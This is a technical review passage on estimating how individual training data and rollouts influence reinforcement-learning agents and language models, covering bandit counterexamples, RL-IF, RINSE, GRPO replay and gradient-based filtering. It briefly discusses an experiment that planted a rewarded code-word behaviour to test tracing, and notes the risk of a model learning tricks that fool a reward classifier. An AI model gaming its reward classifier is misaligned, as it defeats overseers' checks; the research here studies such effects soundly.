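Rege's verbal explanation is about a learner that pulls the worse arm, gets no reward, and therefore shifts towards the better one. This can't happen under the rule above, because the update is proportional to $R$. A reward of zero leaves $p$ unchanged, so both influences are zero. The proof relies on a different event, in which the learner pulls the better arm and gets a reward.

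In the proof, $p$ starts at 0.25, and a first reward from arm 1 raises it to 0.5. For the second round, suppose the step size is 2, arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 gives one 99% of the time. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| Second round | Probability after learning from the first reward | Probability without it | Final $p$ after learning from the first reward | Final $p$ without it |
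|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Arm 0 pays | 0.495 | 0.743 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Arm 0 does not pay | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With both rounds, the final $p$ averages 0.502. Removing the first reward but keeping the original second-round probabilities gives 0.512, so the frozen-data change is $+0.010$ and the reward appears slightly harmful. If the changed learner plays the second round itself, the average is 0.268, so the re-collected change is $-0.234$, which means the first reward helped a great deal.

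The frozen calculation is wrong because it trains a learner with $p = 0.25$ on a log in which arm 1 is pulled half the time. The update divides by $p$, so each of those pulls produces an update of $2/0.25 = 8$ instead of 4. A learner that really had $p = 0.25$ would mostly pull arm 0, receive the reward, and settle on that arm.

These settings are extreme, since a single reward moves $p$ from 0.5 to 0.98. Even with such large steps, the signs differ only if arm 0 gives a reward more than about 92% of the time. If it gives a reward half the time, the frozen change is $-0.053$ and the re-collected change is $-0.269$. The signs agree, but the frozen estimate is a fifth of the true size.

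### Different environments, identical logs

Rege proves that no amount of frozen data is enough, in general, to calculate the missing correction. This holds even if we know the probability of every continuation and how the changed learner would end up after each one.

In the counterexample, the learner's internal state $\theta$ after the first round is 0, or $-1$ if it did not learn from that round. The environment then returns 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\theta})$ and 0 otherwise. The final result is the returned value.

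In the original run $\theta = 0$, so the probability is one half for every $\gamma$, and environments with different values of $\gamma$ produce the same logs. The frozen-data influence is zero in all of them because the log fixes the result. If the changed learner plays the second round itself, the probability falls to 0.12 for $\gamma = 2$ and rises to 0.88 for $\gamma = -2$. The same deletion lowers the average result by 0.38 in the first environment and raises it by 0.38 in the second. To tell whether a deletion lowers or raises the result, one has to know how the environment reacts to the learner or run the changed learner in it.

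### Recovering the correction by reweighting

The environment in that example reacts directly to the learner's internal state, whereas most training environments react only to its actions. Rege shows that this restriction is enough to recover the correction. The next state and the reward may depend on everything recorded so far, but not on the learner's parameters. Each continuation's probability then changes by the factor

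$$\Lambda(c) = \prod_s \frac{\pi'_s(a_s|x_s)}{\pi_s(a_s|x_s)},$$

where $x_s$ and $a_s$ are the state and action at a later step $s$, $\pi_s$ is the original policy at that step, and $\pi'_s$ is the policy after training on the same log without $e$. These are the weights of importance sampling in a new role. In the bandit, the factor is $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$ for arm 1 and $0.75/0.5 = 1.5$ for arm 0. Applying these factors to the frozen results gives 0.268, the correct re-collected average. The original policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the changed policy might take, and the analyst must know the update rule.

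A simulated robot meets the actions-only condition because the simulator computes the next state from the current state and action. Single-turn training of a language model also meets it if the prompts come from a fixed list and a fixed program scores the answers. The prompt is the state, the full response is the action, and the model's parameters affect only the response. A curriculum may also drop a prompt once the log contains enough correct answers, because that decision depends only on the log.

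The condition fails if the trainer chooses prompts by testing the current model and does not log the tests. It also fails if the prompts come from users of a deployed model, who may return or stay away because of conversations outside the log. Rege proves that the influence cannot be recovered from logs when there is unknown dependence of this kind. The condition also fails if a model grades its own answers, but this is less serious because an analyst with the changed parameters could compute the grades the changed model would have given.

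Even where the condition holds, reweighting may be impractical. The formula averages over many runs that share the same history up to $e$, but a real project usually has only one. The factors also multiply over all later actions, so small changes can compound. For example, 100 training steps with 64 responses per step and 1,000 tokens per response produce 6.4 million tokens. If removing $e$ shifts each token's log-probability by about 0.0001, independently of the others, most weights stay within about 30% of 1. If the shifts are about 0.001, it would take roughly 600 reweighted runs to match the precision of one run of the changed model.

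Retraining is the direct alternative. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter language model a bonus for answering a nonsense word with a particular code. Retraining without the rollouts that had earned the bonus cut the share of test prompts that produced the code by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random had no effect. Interpreting the size of such drops requires knowing whether the later rollouts came from the original log or from the retrained model.

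### Small steps and short windows

Frozen data give a good approximation when the learner changes slowly. For the two-armed bandit, Rege bounds the gap between the two influences. Suppose $p$ stays between $k$ and $1-k$, the step size $\eta$ is constant and small enough, and $H$ rounds remain after $e$. The gap is then at most

$$\frac{S\,H^2\,\eta^2}{16\,k^3},$$

where $S$ is the steepest slope of the final result as a function of $p$. Halving the step size cuts this bound to a quarter, while the influence itself roughly halves, so the frozen estimate becomes relatively more accurate.

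This holds for a fixed number of rounds. Smaller steps usually require more rounds, and halving $\eta$ while doubling $H$ leaves the bound unchanged, so a low learning rate is no guarantee over a whole training run. The bound also becomes very loose for policies that almost rule out some actions. At $k = 0.01$, the factor $1/k^3$ is a million, and language models give most possible tokens a probability far below 0.01.

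Rege also defines a compromise in which the data respond to the deletion for a set number of rounds and are then frozen. Each frozen round adds an error that depends on how far the deletion has shifted the parameters by then, how strongly this shift would change the newly collected data, and how much those data affect the final result. The one-round scores of Hu and colleagues can be seen as a rough version of this compromise with a very short window.

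### RL-IF

Liu and colleagues estimate both terms for PPO agents with a method they call RL-IF. It tracks $\Delta$, the shift in the parameters that results from removing one record. Each later update changes the shift to

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Delta - \underbrace{\eta\,\bar H\,\Delta}_{\text{optimisation}} - \underbrace{\eta\;\overline{\nabla\ell(x)\,\nabla\log P(x)^\top}\;\Delta_{\text{start}}}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

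The bars denote averages over the batch, $\bar H$ is the Hessian of the loss $\ell$, and $P(x)$ is the probability that the policy collects record $x$. The optimisation term accounts for the change in the same batch's gradient once the parameters have shifted. The sampling term accounts for the different batch that the shifted policy would have collected. The sampling term uses $\Delta_{\text{start}}$, the shift at the start of the round, because the policy collects its data then. The score is the final shift multiplied by the gradient of the chosen measure, and one backward pass through the training log can score every record.

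In practice, Liu and colleagues replace $\log P(x)$ with the log-probability of the recorded action in the recorded state. This leaves out how earlier actions affect which states the agent reaches. For a walking robot, this omitted effect may account for much of the sampling effect, because one fall changes every later state in the episode. The replacement omits nothing in single-turn language-model training with fixed prompts.

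To test the scores, they chose 100 random sets of 4,096 records from two consecutive rounds of training on the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah. For each set, they retrained 32 times without it and let the changed policy collect new data. The table gives the rank correlation between the summed scores and the measured effects. TracIn, the method that Hu and colleagues adapted, multiplies the gradients of the record and the chosen measure. It does not account for how later updates alter the shift in parameters that the record causes.

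| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the sampling effect adds little. However, their test has only two rounds, so the changed policy collects just one new batch, which limits how much the effect could add. The correlations are also low, accounting for less than 5% of the variation in ranks, so most of the measured effect is either noise or something that neither version captures. The deletions are also large, while RL-IF is an approximation for small changes. At the batch size of the main experiments, two rounds contain 8,192 records, so each deleted set would be half of the data.

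The result was different in FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent must avoid holes in the ice. The researchers removed single records and again let the changed policy collect new data. The estimates' correlation with the measured effects was 0.69 with the sampling term, 0.46 without it, and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the advantage of including the sampling term is uncertain. It does fit Rege's result for small steps, because the learning rate in FrozenLake was 50 times the rate used for the two robots.

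Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the sampling effect relative to the optimisation effect. The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks with every round after the deletion and that the product of learning rate, updates per round and curvature is below 1. In Ant, they measured a curvature of 2,400 and used a learning rate of 0.0001. With at least 20 updates per round, the product is at least 4.8, so the bound does not explain why the sampling term made no difference there.

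Their longer tests, over as many as five rounds, compare the scores with the results of retraining on fixed data. RL-IF kept a high correlation with the measured effects, while TracIn did well only over a single round. An earlier workshop paper by members of the same group, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also kept the rollouts fixed and found strong correlations. The evidence that scores are accurate over several rounds therefore applies to influence measured with later data held fixed.

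### Filtering a log and training on it again

Liu and colleagues use the version without the sampling term to filter data, in a procedure called RINSE. The agent first trains normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if its return falls. RINSE then scores all the records from those rounds and removes the most harmful ones, usually 10%. It resets the agent to its state before those rounds and retrains it on the remaining records. Frozen-data influence is the right quantity here because the retraining reuses the old data.

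On six control tasks, RINSE needed 25 to 55% fewer new rollouts than standard PPO to reach the same returns. The second pass takes extra computation, so the change in training time ranged from a 36% decrease in HalfCheetah to a 16% increase in FrozenLake. The highest average return in Ant rose from 734 to 1,643, although with a standard error of 409 over three runs. In every task, RINSE needed fewer rollouts than iterative influence-based filtering, Hu and colleagues' method of removing harmful records within each round.

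In HalfCheetah, discard ratios of 50% and above led to lower final returns than no filtering. This could happen even if each record's score were accurate, because the influence of a group of records is not the sum of their individual influences.

RINSE was also applied to GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to make its replies less toxic. The prompts came from a fixed dataset and the rewards from a fixed hate-speech classifier, so this training met the actions-only condition. Each of the 300 rounds used 64 responses of 30 tokens, and RINSE worked in windows of two rounds. It reached standard training's lowest toxicity in less than a third of the wall-clock time, even though each step took about 1.5 times as long. At equal toxicity, its text was no less fluent or varied.

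The researchers measured toxicity with a second classifier to avoid rewarding tricks that fool the training classifier. However, the second classifier comes from a toolkit for Danish and the test prompts are English Wikipedia comments, which weakens the measurements. The training reward also rose faster with RINSE, which supports the result, but the second classifier was meant to check that same reward.

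In Ant and HalfCheetah, lengthening the window helped up to about five rounds. Windows of eight or ten rounds did no better than five and sometimes slightly worse. Liu and colleagues attribute such limits to a growing mismatch between the retrained policy and the older policies that produced the log.

### Learning from another agent's data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) found a more drastic version of this mismatch in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of Double DQN agents on 57 Atari games. The active agent played the game, and the passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order. At the start, the two networks differed only in their random weights. The passive agents generally performed far worse, and after 100 million steps the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

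Starting from the same weights did not solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent normally, froze its policy, and let a copy continue training on data from the frozen policy. The copy's performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though it had started with the same policy that produced the data.

The main cause seems to be extrapolation error on actions that rarely occur in the data. Errors in the targets made this worse but were not needed for the collapse, because performance also collapsed when the network learned directly from the observed returns. Letting the passive agent collect 10 to 20% of its own training data reduced the gap substantially, and letting it collect half closed the gap. The gap also disappeared when only the last layer of the network learned passively.

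An agent retrained without $e$ on the original log is also a passive learner. If it does worse than the original agent, that may be because it could not test its own mistakes, regardless of what $e$ contained. A control run on the full log doesn't help if it uses the same starting weights and batches, because it reproduces the original agent. A better control removes the same number of other experiences, chosen at random, and trains on the rest of the log in the same way. Any check of PIToD's scores by retraining would need this control too.

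Ostrovski and colleagues' pairs of agents began with entirely different weights, a much larger disturbance than one missing experience. We don't know how quickly a small deletion would lead to a comparable difference. The failure also depends on a Q-function that overvalues untried actions, so it may be weaker in policy-gradient training of language models, which often doesn't use a Q-function.

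## Which techniques carry over to on-policy training of language models

RL training of language models usually has no replay buffer. In each round, the current model writes several responses to every prompt in a batch, and a program or a reward model scores them. The trainer converts the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each response did than expected. It then updates the model to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and discards the responses before the next round. Here, a rollout is one full response, and the state at any point is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

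The two main algorithms differ in how they decide what to expect. PPO trains a critic, which in language models is typically a copy of the model that outputs a single number, $V(s_t)$, the return expected from state $s_t$. The TD errors of the critic give each token its own advantage:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, collect eight responses to each of 64 prompts per round and make two passes over the resulting 512 rollouts.

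Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic and compares each response with the others to the same prompt. If the $G$ responses in a group have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, every token of response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one $-0.58$.

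Both algorithms limit how far one round can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The trainer maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage stops receiving a gradient once its probability passes 0.12.

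### Absolute advantage in place of TD error

PPO's critic supplies TD errors, which a trainer can use as priorities within a round. Hu and colleagues tried this on two small control tasks, sampling records from each batch by the rank of their absolute TD error. Learning was faster than with ordinary PPO in FrozenLake but slower in LunarLander. They suggest that noise in the critic's estimates harms learning more in a small, fresh batch than in a large, varied buffer.

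GRPO has no TD errors. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, use the absolute advantage $|A_i|$ as the priority of a stored rollout. It scales the response's gradient, much as the TD error scales the gradient of a Q-value. With right-or-wrong rewards, it depends only on the share $p$ of correct responses in the group:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

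If one response in a group of eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65, and the seven wrong responses each have an advantage of $-0.38$. In an evenly split group, every response has an absolute advantage of 1. The highest priorities therefore go to rare successes on hard prompts and rare failures on easy ones. With the exponent of 0.5 that Yoo and colleagues use, the single correct response is sampled about 2.6 times as often as each wrong one.

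If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives no gradient, unless the trainer adds another term such as a penalty for drifting from the original model. Such groups are common. Yoo and colleagues found mixed rewards in only 34% of groups when training a 0.6-billion-parameter model and in 49% with 4 billion parameters. Removing one response from a group of eight correct ones leaves seven correct ones, which give no gradient either. A priority of zero thus means that the response had no influence on the policy, as long as the trainer doesn't also use the group's results to choose later prompts. A TD error of zero doesn't show that an experience had no influence. In the toy task of Schaul and colleagues, everything the agent learned came from one experience, which ended up with a TD error near zero.

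A high priority is less informative because the only correct response has an advantage of 2.65 whether it contains a good argument or a lucky guess.

*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* describes using the group advantages to prioritize problems instead of stored responses. The current model writes new responses to the chosen problems, so the data remain on-policy. The average absolute advantage in a group is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half the responses are correct. A priority based on this average would rank a problem with four successes in eight attempts (1.0) above one with a single success (0.66), whereas a priority for individual responses puts the single successful response first.

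### The exact influence on the group mean

The formulas of Gottesman and colleagues have no Q-function to work on in GRPO. What they can handle is the group mean, which estimates the reward that the current policy expects on a prompt. It is an importance-sampling estimate in which every weight is 1, because the policy under evaluation wrote the responses itself. The rule for removing one item from an average gives

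$$\mu_{-j} - \mu = \frac{\mu - r_j}{G-1}.$$

In the group with two correct responses out of eight, removing a correct one changes the mean by $(0.25 - 1)/7 \approx -0.107$, and removing a wrong one changes it by $0.25/7 \approx +0.036$.

These numbers are exact, but they describe an estimate for one prompt, not the model's behaviour. We can extend the calculation to the update. Removing a correct response before computing the advantages leaves one success in seven. The advantage of the remaining success rises from 1.73 to 2.45, and that of each failure weakens from $-0.58$ to $-0.41$. The sum of the correct responses' advantages, divided by the size of the group, measures the group's total push towards correct responses. It falls from 0.433 to 0.350, or by 19%. If we keep the original advantages and leave out only the deleted response's own gradient, it falls by half. GRPO therefore partly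 compensates for a lost success by giving more weight to the remaining one. If the group had only one success, removing it would leave seven equal rewards, and the gradient of the whole group would vanish.

A response's influence on the group mean does not depend on its content. A sound derivation and a lucky guess with the same reward have the same influence, but the derivation may teach the model a method that works on other prompts, while the guess may teach it a bad habit. What the model learns depends on the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities, how these overlap with the gradients for other prompts, and every later update and rollout.

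PPO does have a critic, but it is a deep network, so the linear formula could at best handle its final layer.

The trainer can store the exact probability of every token, an advantage that importance sampling lacks with hospital records. But the weights still multiply across all the tokens in a response, and there can be thousands. Suppose the log-probabilities under a newer policy differ from the stored ones by about 0.02 per token, independently of each other. For responses of $T$ tokens, the effective sample size is then roughly $e^{-0.0004\,T}$ times the number of rollouts, which is 99% for 30 tokens, 67% for 1,000 and 4% for 8,192.

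The per-token ratios in PPO and GRPO don't blow up this way, but each one corrects only for the choice of that token given the preceding text, not for how likely the newer policy was to write that text. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.01, well inside the clipping range, the newer policy is about 21,000 times as likely to write the whole response as the older one.

### Masks in language models

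Hiraoka and colleagues had to assign 5,000 experiences to each mask in turn-over dropout, even though their robot agents replayed early experiences thousands of times. By contrast, a GRPO rollout is typically used for one update, and a rollout in Shu and colleagues' PPO is used for two.

Masks also lose much of their purpose when each experience is used only once. The immediate effect of one gradient step is the step size times the gradient, which the trainer can compute directly. How that effect develops through later updates and rollouts remains unknown, and masks do not isolate these indirect effects.

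Turn-over dropout is also difficult to combine with PPO and GRPO because the full network collects the data, whereas these algorithms assume that the policy they update wrote the responses. If the full model writes a response and a masked half trains on it, the ratios $\rho$ differ from 1 even before the first update, and clipping may discard some of the gradient. The trainer could generate each batch with the same mask it will use to train on it, but the responses would then come from a weaker model than the one people will eventually use.

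In GRPO, a mask also cannot isolate a single response, because that response's reward affects the advantages of the other seven responses in its group. Training on those seven would spread its influence into their own parts of the network. The smallest unit a mask can isolate is therefore the whole group of responses to one prompt, though using one mask per batch of rollouts would be simpler.

Adapters are the natural place for such masks, as in the BERT experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues. Suppose training takes 1,000 batches and each has its own mask. If the masks switch 20 separate adapters on and off, the rough formula for noise from overlapping masks gives

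$$\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{M-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{999}{19}} \approx 7.3,$$

where $G$ is now the number of batches and $M$ the number of adapters. The noise would be seven times the signal. Low-rank adapters offer finer divisions, because each is a sum of simple matrices of rank one. With 16 of these in each of 200 weight matrices, there are 3,200 pieces to mask and the ratio falls to 0.56. But the pieces learn to work together, and Hiraoka and colleagues chose to mask whole blocks because masking smaller parts did more harm to learning.

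The nearest evidence from language models comes from pretraining. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models with some neurons shared by all documents and others assigned to each document, which were active whenever that document appeared. Memorized text collected in the document-specific neurons, and removing those neurons reduced memorization while largely preserving general language ability. The method worked in models with around a billion parameters.

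This is encouraging evidence that masks can localize what a language model learns from particular data, but weaker evidence that they can estimate influence. The shared neurons train on every document and keep the general patterns learned from each one, so removing a document's own neurons does not produce a model that never saw it. The method also depends on training on the same data repeatedly, which doesn't happen with rollouts.

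Prompts are reused more often than individual responses. Shu and colleagues go through their prompts five times, with eight responses each time and two passes over each response, so each prompt accounts for 80 response gradients. A mask tied to a group of prompts, such as all the geometry problems, would therefore get much more training than one tied to a rollout. That seems the more promising experiment, although it would estimate the influence of the prompts, not of any particular response.

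### Retraining without a cluster of rollouts

Deleting a cluster and retraining only requires the trainer to have saved the rollouts or be willing to generate new ones. It doesn't need a Q-function or masks. Nautiyal's experiment with a planted code word is direct evidence that the method works in GRPO.

Two features of that experiment limit how far it generalizes. The model had seen ten examples of the association in supervised training before RL began, and in one run it still produced the code word on about 65% of test prompts after the deletion. The retraining therefore measured only what RL had added to the behaviour. Nautiyal also knew which rollouts to delete. In a real investigation, someone would have to find that cluster of rollouts first, and they could not find a behaviour such as flattery by searching for a single word.

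Retraining to measure influence takes a long time when responses are long. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and each run took over 140 hours. At that rate, removing each of eight clusters with three random seeds, plus three runs on all the data, would take 27 runs and more than five months if they run one after another.

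Training again on saved rollouts skips the generation step, but how much this saves depends on the task. In the toxicity experiment of Hu and colleagues, where responses have 30 tokens, generation and scoring took 1.6 of the 88 seconds in a round, so skipping generation would save almost no time. For long reasoning problems, Yoo and colleagues note that generating the responses takes most of the compute.

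Retraining on saved rollouts after deleting some of them measures only their influence on learning from a fixed dataset. As with any learner that doesn't collect its own data, this needs a control that deletes a random set of the same size from the same log.

### Filtering by gradient similarity

Because of these costs, researchers who work with language models mostly use gradients to decide which rollouts to keep. Let $g_j$ be the direction in which rollout $j$ would move the parameters, and let $f$ be a measure that should rise. As in TracIn, the score of rollout $j$ is the product of two gradients:

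$$I_j = \nabla f(\theta)^\top g_j.$$

A positive score means the rollout pushes the model in a useful direction. The methods below differ mainly in where they get the reference direction $\nabla f$.

Hu and colleagues compute $f$ from the round itself. For language models, $f$ is the log-probability times the advantage at the last token, where the reward model assigns its reward, averaged over the round's responses. They used it to make GPT-Neo less toxic, in rounds of 256 responses. Discarding the responses with negative influence scores, about half the data, cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds, including about two seconds to compute the scores. Training also converged to a higher reward in about half as many rounds, so the total time fell by three quarters. The doubt about a Danish classifier that applies to RL-IF's toxicity measurements applies to these as well.

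The choice of $f$ mattered a great deal. The measure that Hu and colleagues had designed for control tasks does not single out the last token. With this measure, the filtered model improved quickly at first, then levelled off at the same level as ordinary PPO.

Each record is scored against the batch that contains it, so errors in the batch could distort the scores. Hu and colleagues argue that errors in individual records largely average out as long as PPO is improving overall. When a round of ordinary PPO made the policy worse, filtering that round sometimes failed too. In FrozenLake, the critic had given many of the worst-scoring records advantages with the wrong sign, which reinforced steps away from the goal. GRPO has no critic, but its group mean is also noisy. With a true success rate of 25% and eight responses, the mean has a standard error of 0.15.

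Shu and colleagues score rollouts against an outside reference, the gradient that would make the model more likely to write a set of human-approved solutions. They drop rollouts with negative scores and give more weight to those with higher scores. With a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 40.3% with PPO to 46.1%. Across five models, three datasets and three measures, the method was significantly better in 36 of 45 comparisons. Scoring takes 0.12 seconds per rollout, or about a minute per round at the start. Later rounds are faster because more rollouts have negative scores and are dropped.

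The significance tests are weaker than they look because the standard errors appear to come from evaluating the trained model five times, not from training it five times, and so would leave out variation between training runs. Some of the gain over PPO may also come from the approved solutions, which PPO could not access during RL. However, discarding half the rollouts at random did worse, and among responses with correct answers, flawed reasoning was more common when the score was negative. This is consistent with the scores reflecting more than the final answer.

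Jia and colleagues drop the separate measure and compare each response's gradient with the average gradient of its group. They discard the response if the two gradients point in opposing directions. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter model scored 47.2% before training. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 48.3% and the filter to 54.8%, averaged over five runs. But removing 5% of responses at random reached 52.1%, while removing 10% at random gave 45.1%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The GRPO baseline was evidently weak, so the size of the filter's improvement is hard to interpret.

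They also tried leaving a response's own gradient out of the average, so that it can't count in its own favor. This variant did slightly worse on GSM8K (54.2%) but better in the long mathematics runs, where the number of problems the model solved by majority vote rose from 7 to 11 out of 30, while with ordinary GRPO it stayed at 7. Each of these results comes from one run.

A simple case shows what the leave-one-out score responds to. Suppose that the log-probability gradients of all responses in a group have length 1 and that any two have the same inner product $c$. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the other responses' advantages add up to $-A_j$, and the score of response $j$ is

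$$\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i \ne j} A_i A_j\, c = -\frac{c\,A_j^2}{G-1}.$$

If $c$ is positive, as we might expect for answers to the same question, every response gets a negative score, and the lone success among eight gets the lowest. The stricter filter keeps a response only if it resembles the responses with advantages of the same sign more than it resembles the others. It could therefore remove a rare correct solution that takes an unusual approach. When the response's own gradient is included, its score becomes $A_j^2(1-c)/G$, which is never negative. The stricter filter still did best on the hard problems, but its score measures a response's agreement with the group rather than its value.

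All these scores also assume plain gradient steps, whereas language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't be clearly interpreted as showing what would have happened if a given record had been left out.

### Finding the rollouts behind a behaviour

A filter can improve training even if it cannot identify which rollouts caused a behaviour. Nautiyal tested whether a method could identify them in three GRPO runs with the planted code word. The rollouts that received a bonus came early in training, and a good method should have ranked them at the top. Of the N top-ranked rollouts, where N is the number that received a bonus, 38 to 42% had received one, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, without reference to the code word, gave nearly the same result.

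This result follows from how GRPO computes advantages. A group with equal rewards gives no gradient, and the bonus created differences in reward, so a large gradient was a sign that the bonus had been applied somewhere in that step. Within the steps that produced a gradient, every method performed at chance. The test could not have succeeded there, because Nautiyal had stored only one gradient per step, shared by all its rollouts.

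Nautiyal therefore computed separate gradients for new responses from a saved checkpoint, to test whether responses that contained the code word would score higher than others to the same prompt, after correcting for how fluent they were. On this test, 0.5 is chance. The three runs gave 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, and a new sample of responses from the second run's checkpoint gave 0.53. Someone with only one of these samples could have concluded that the method works or that it does not, depending on which sample they had.

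The signal was more stable at the level of tokens. In all three runs, the gradient of the code word pointed in a similar direction to a reference gradient computed where the word occurred in real responses. In a long response, the few tokens that matter contribute little to the total gradient, so scoring short passages instead of whole rollouts may work better, at least for behaviours confined to a few words.

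I would trust a gradient score much more as a filter than as an explanation, because the outcome of filtering is easy to check.

### Bringing back the replay buffer

If generating responses takes most of the compute, discarding them after one update is wasteful, and several groups have reintroduced replay. *RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) first collects responses with verified answers, then mixes them with new ones in later training. With a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, from 19.8% to 22.3% on the 2025 AIME, and from 77.0% to 82.2% on the 2023 AMC. An AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain on the 2024 set is about half a problem.

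*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores successful responses to questions that the model solves only some of the time. Half the questions in a batch come from this buffer, and for each one the trainer combines one stored success with seven new responses. Only one response in 16 is therefore old, but it can have a large effect. If the seven new responses are all wrong, they would give no gradient by themselves. Adding the stored success gives all eight responses nonzero advantages, so deleting that one entry would remove the whole group's contribution.

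Across five models, the average gain over on-policy training was 3.5 points on mathematics and 7.6 on other reasoning tests. On-policy training collapsed for one of them, Llama-3.1 8B, which may inflate the averages. With the main test model, the gains were 3.0 and 1.9 points. Taking three quarters of the questions from the buffer instead of half gave worse results than no replay.

The exact size of these gains is open to some doubt. Zhan and colleagues choose among difficulty levels with a bell curve centred on a 50% success rate, with a standard deviation of 1. Success rates only range from 0 to 1, so the curve is almost flat over that range, and questions solved half the time have a weight only 7% higher than questions solved one time in eight. Raising the standard deviation to 1.5 would reduce this difference to 3%, yet the average mathematics score fell from 48.4 to 46.2, compared with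 45.3 for on-policy training. If the formula is right as printed, such a small change can hardly explain the drop, and differences between runs may be nearly as large as the gain itself.

Yoo and colleagues control staleness more tightly. They delete stored rollouts after ten training steps. They keep every new rollout in the batch and add half as many old ones, which they sample according to absolute advantage. The table compares average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs. The two simpler versions of replay sample whole groups from a single pool of old and new data.

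| Model size | No replay | Uniform replay | Replay by spread of rewards | Replay by absolute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 11.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| 4 billion | 27.8% | 26.9% | 26.0% | 29.4% |

The improvement for the largest model in the table is smaller than the standard deviation across its runs, which is 2.3 points, and a single run of an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain. Part of the improvement comes from extra computation, since replay adds training tokens. With equal training tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model's lead on the competition problems was 0.75 points.

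How old data enter the batch seems to matter at least as much as the priority. With the same priority but a single pool, the four-billion-parameter model scored 23.5%, below the 26.7% it reached without replay in that comparison. Allowing rollouts to age for 60 steps instead of ten lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%, although more than 99% of the per-token ratios stayed inside the clipping range. This is consistent with small per-token differences adding up over a long response. Both comparisons used one training run per setting.

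A buffer makes some of the older methods applicable again, though to different degrees. In Yoo and colleagues' setup, a stored rollout is replayed 0.5 times on average before it expires, so it is used in an average of 1.5 updates in total. Turn-over dropout's masks would still have little influence to detect. ExGRPO keeps a successful response until the model solves the question in every attempt, so the same response can be reused many times and would have more influence for turn-over dropout to detect.

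Zhan and colleagues also describe a problem for which an influence estimate would be useful. Their models began to put invalid code blocks into answers to mathematics problems, which they attribute to stored successes that the model had been very uncertain about. Replaying a lucky success reinforces the flawed reasoning behind it, much as replaying jackpots too often led an agent to prefer a bad gamble. Zhan and colleagues therefore replay the stored success with the lowest entropy, meaning the one the current model is least uncertain about. Their explanation is plausible, but they support it only by inspection. A test would be to delete the suspect entries from the buffer, retrain, and compare the result with retraining after random deletions.

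### Verdicts by technique

| Technique | What it needs | Does it carry over? | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay | A priority for each rollout, and a buffer of recent ones | Yes, with the absolute advantage in place of the TD error | Yoo and colleagues: gains of 0.6 to 1.7 points, none in one larger run |
| Exact influence on a value estimate | An average or a linear fit | Only for the group mean, which reveals little about behaviour | None beyond the arithmetic |
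| Turn-over dropout | Repeated training on the same data with a fixed mask | Poorly for rollouts used once; perhaps for groups of prompts or long-lived buffer entries | Indirect: document-specific neurons in pretraining (Ghosal and colleagues) |
| Retraining without a cluster | Saved or new rollouts, a candidate cluster and many full runs | Yes, at a high price | Nautiyal: deleting the known cause weakened the behaviour, random deletion did not |
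| Gradient similarity | A gradient for each rollout and a reference direction | Yes as a filter; unreliable for tracing a behaviour to its source | Hu and colleagues, Shu and colleagues and Jia and colleagues for filtering; Nautiyal against tracing |
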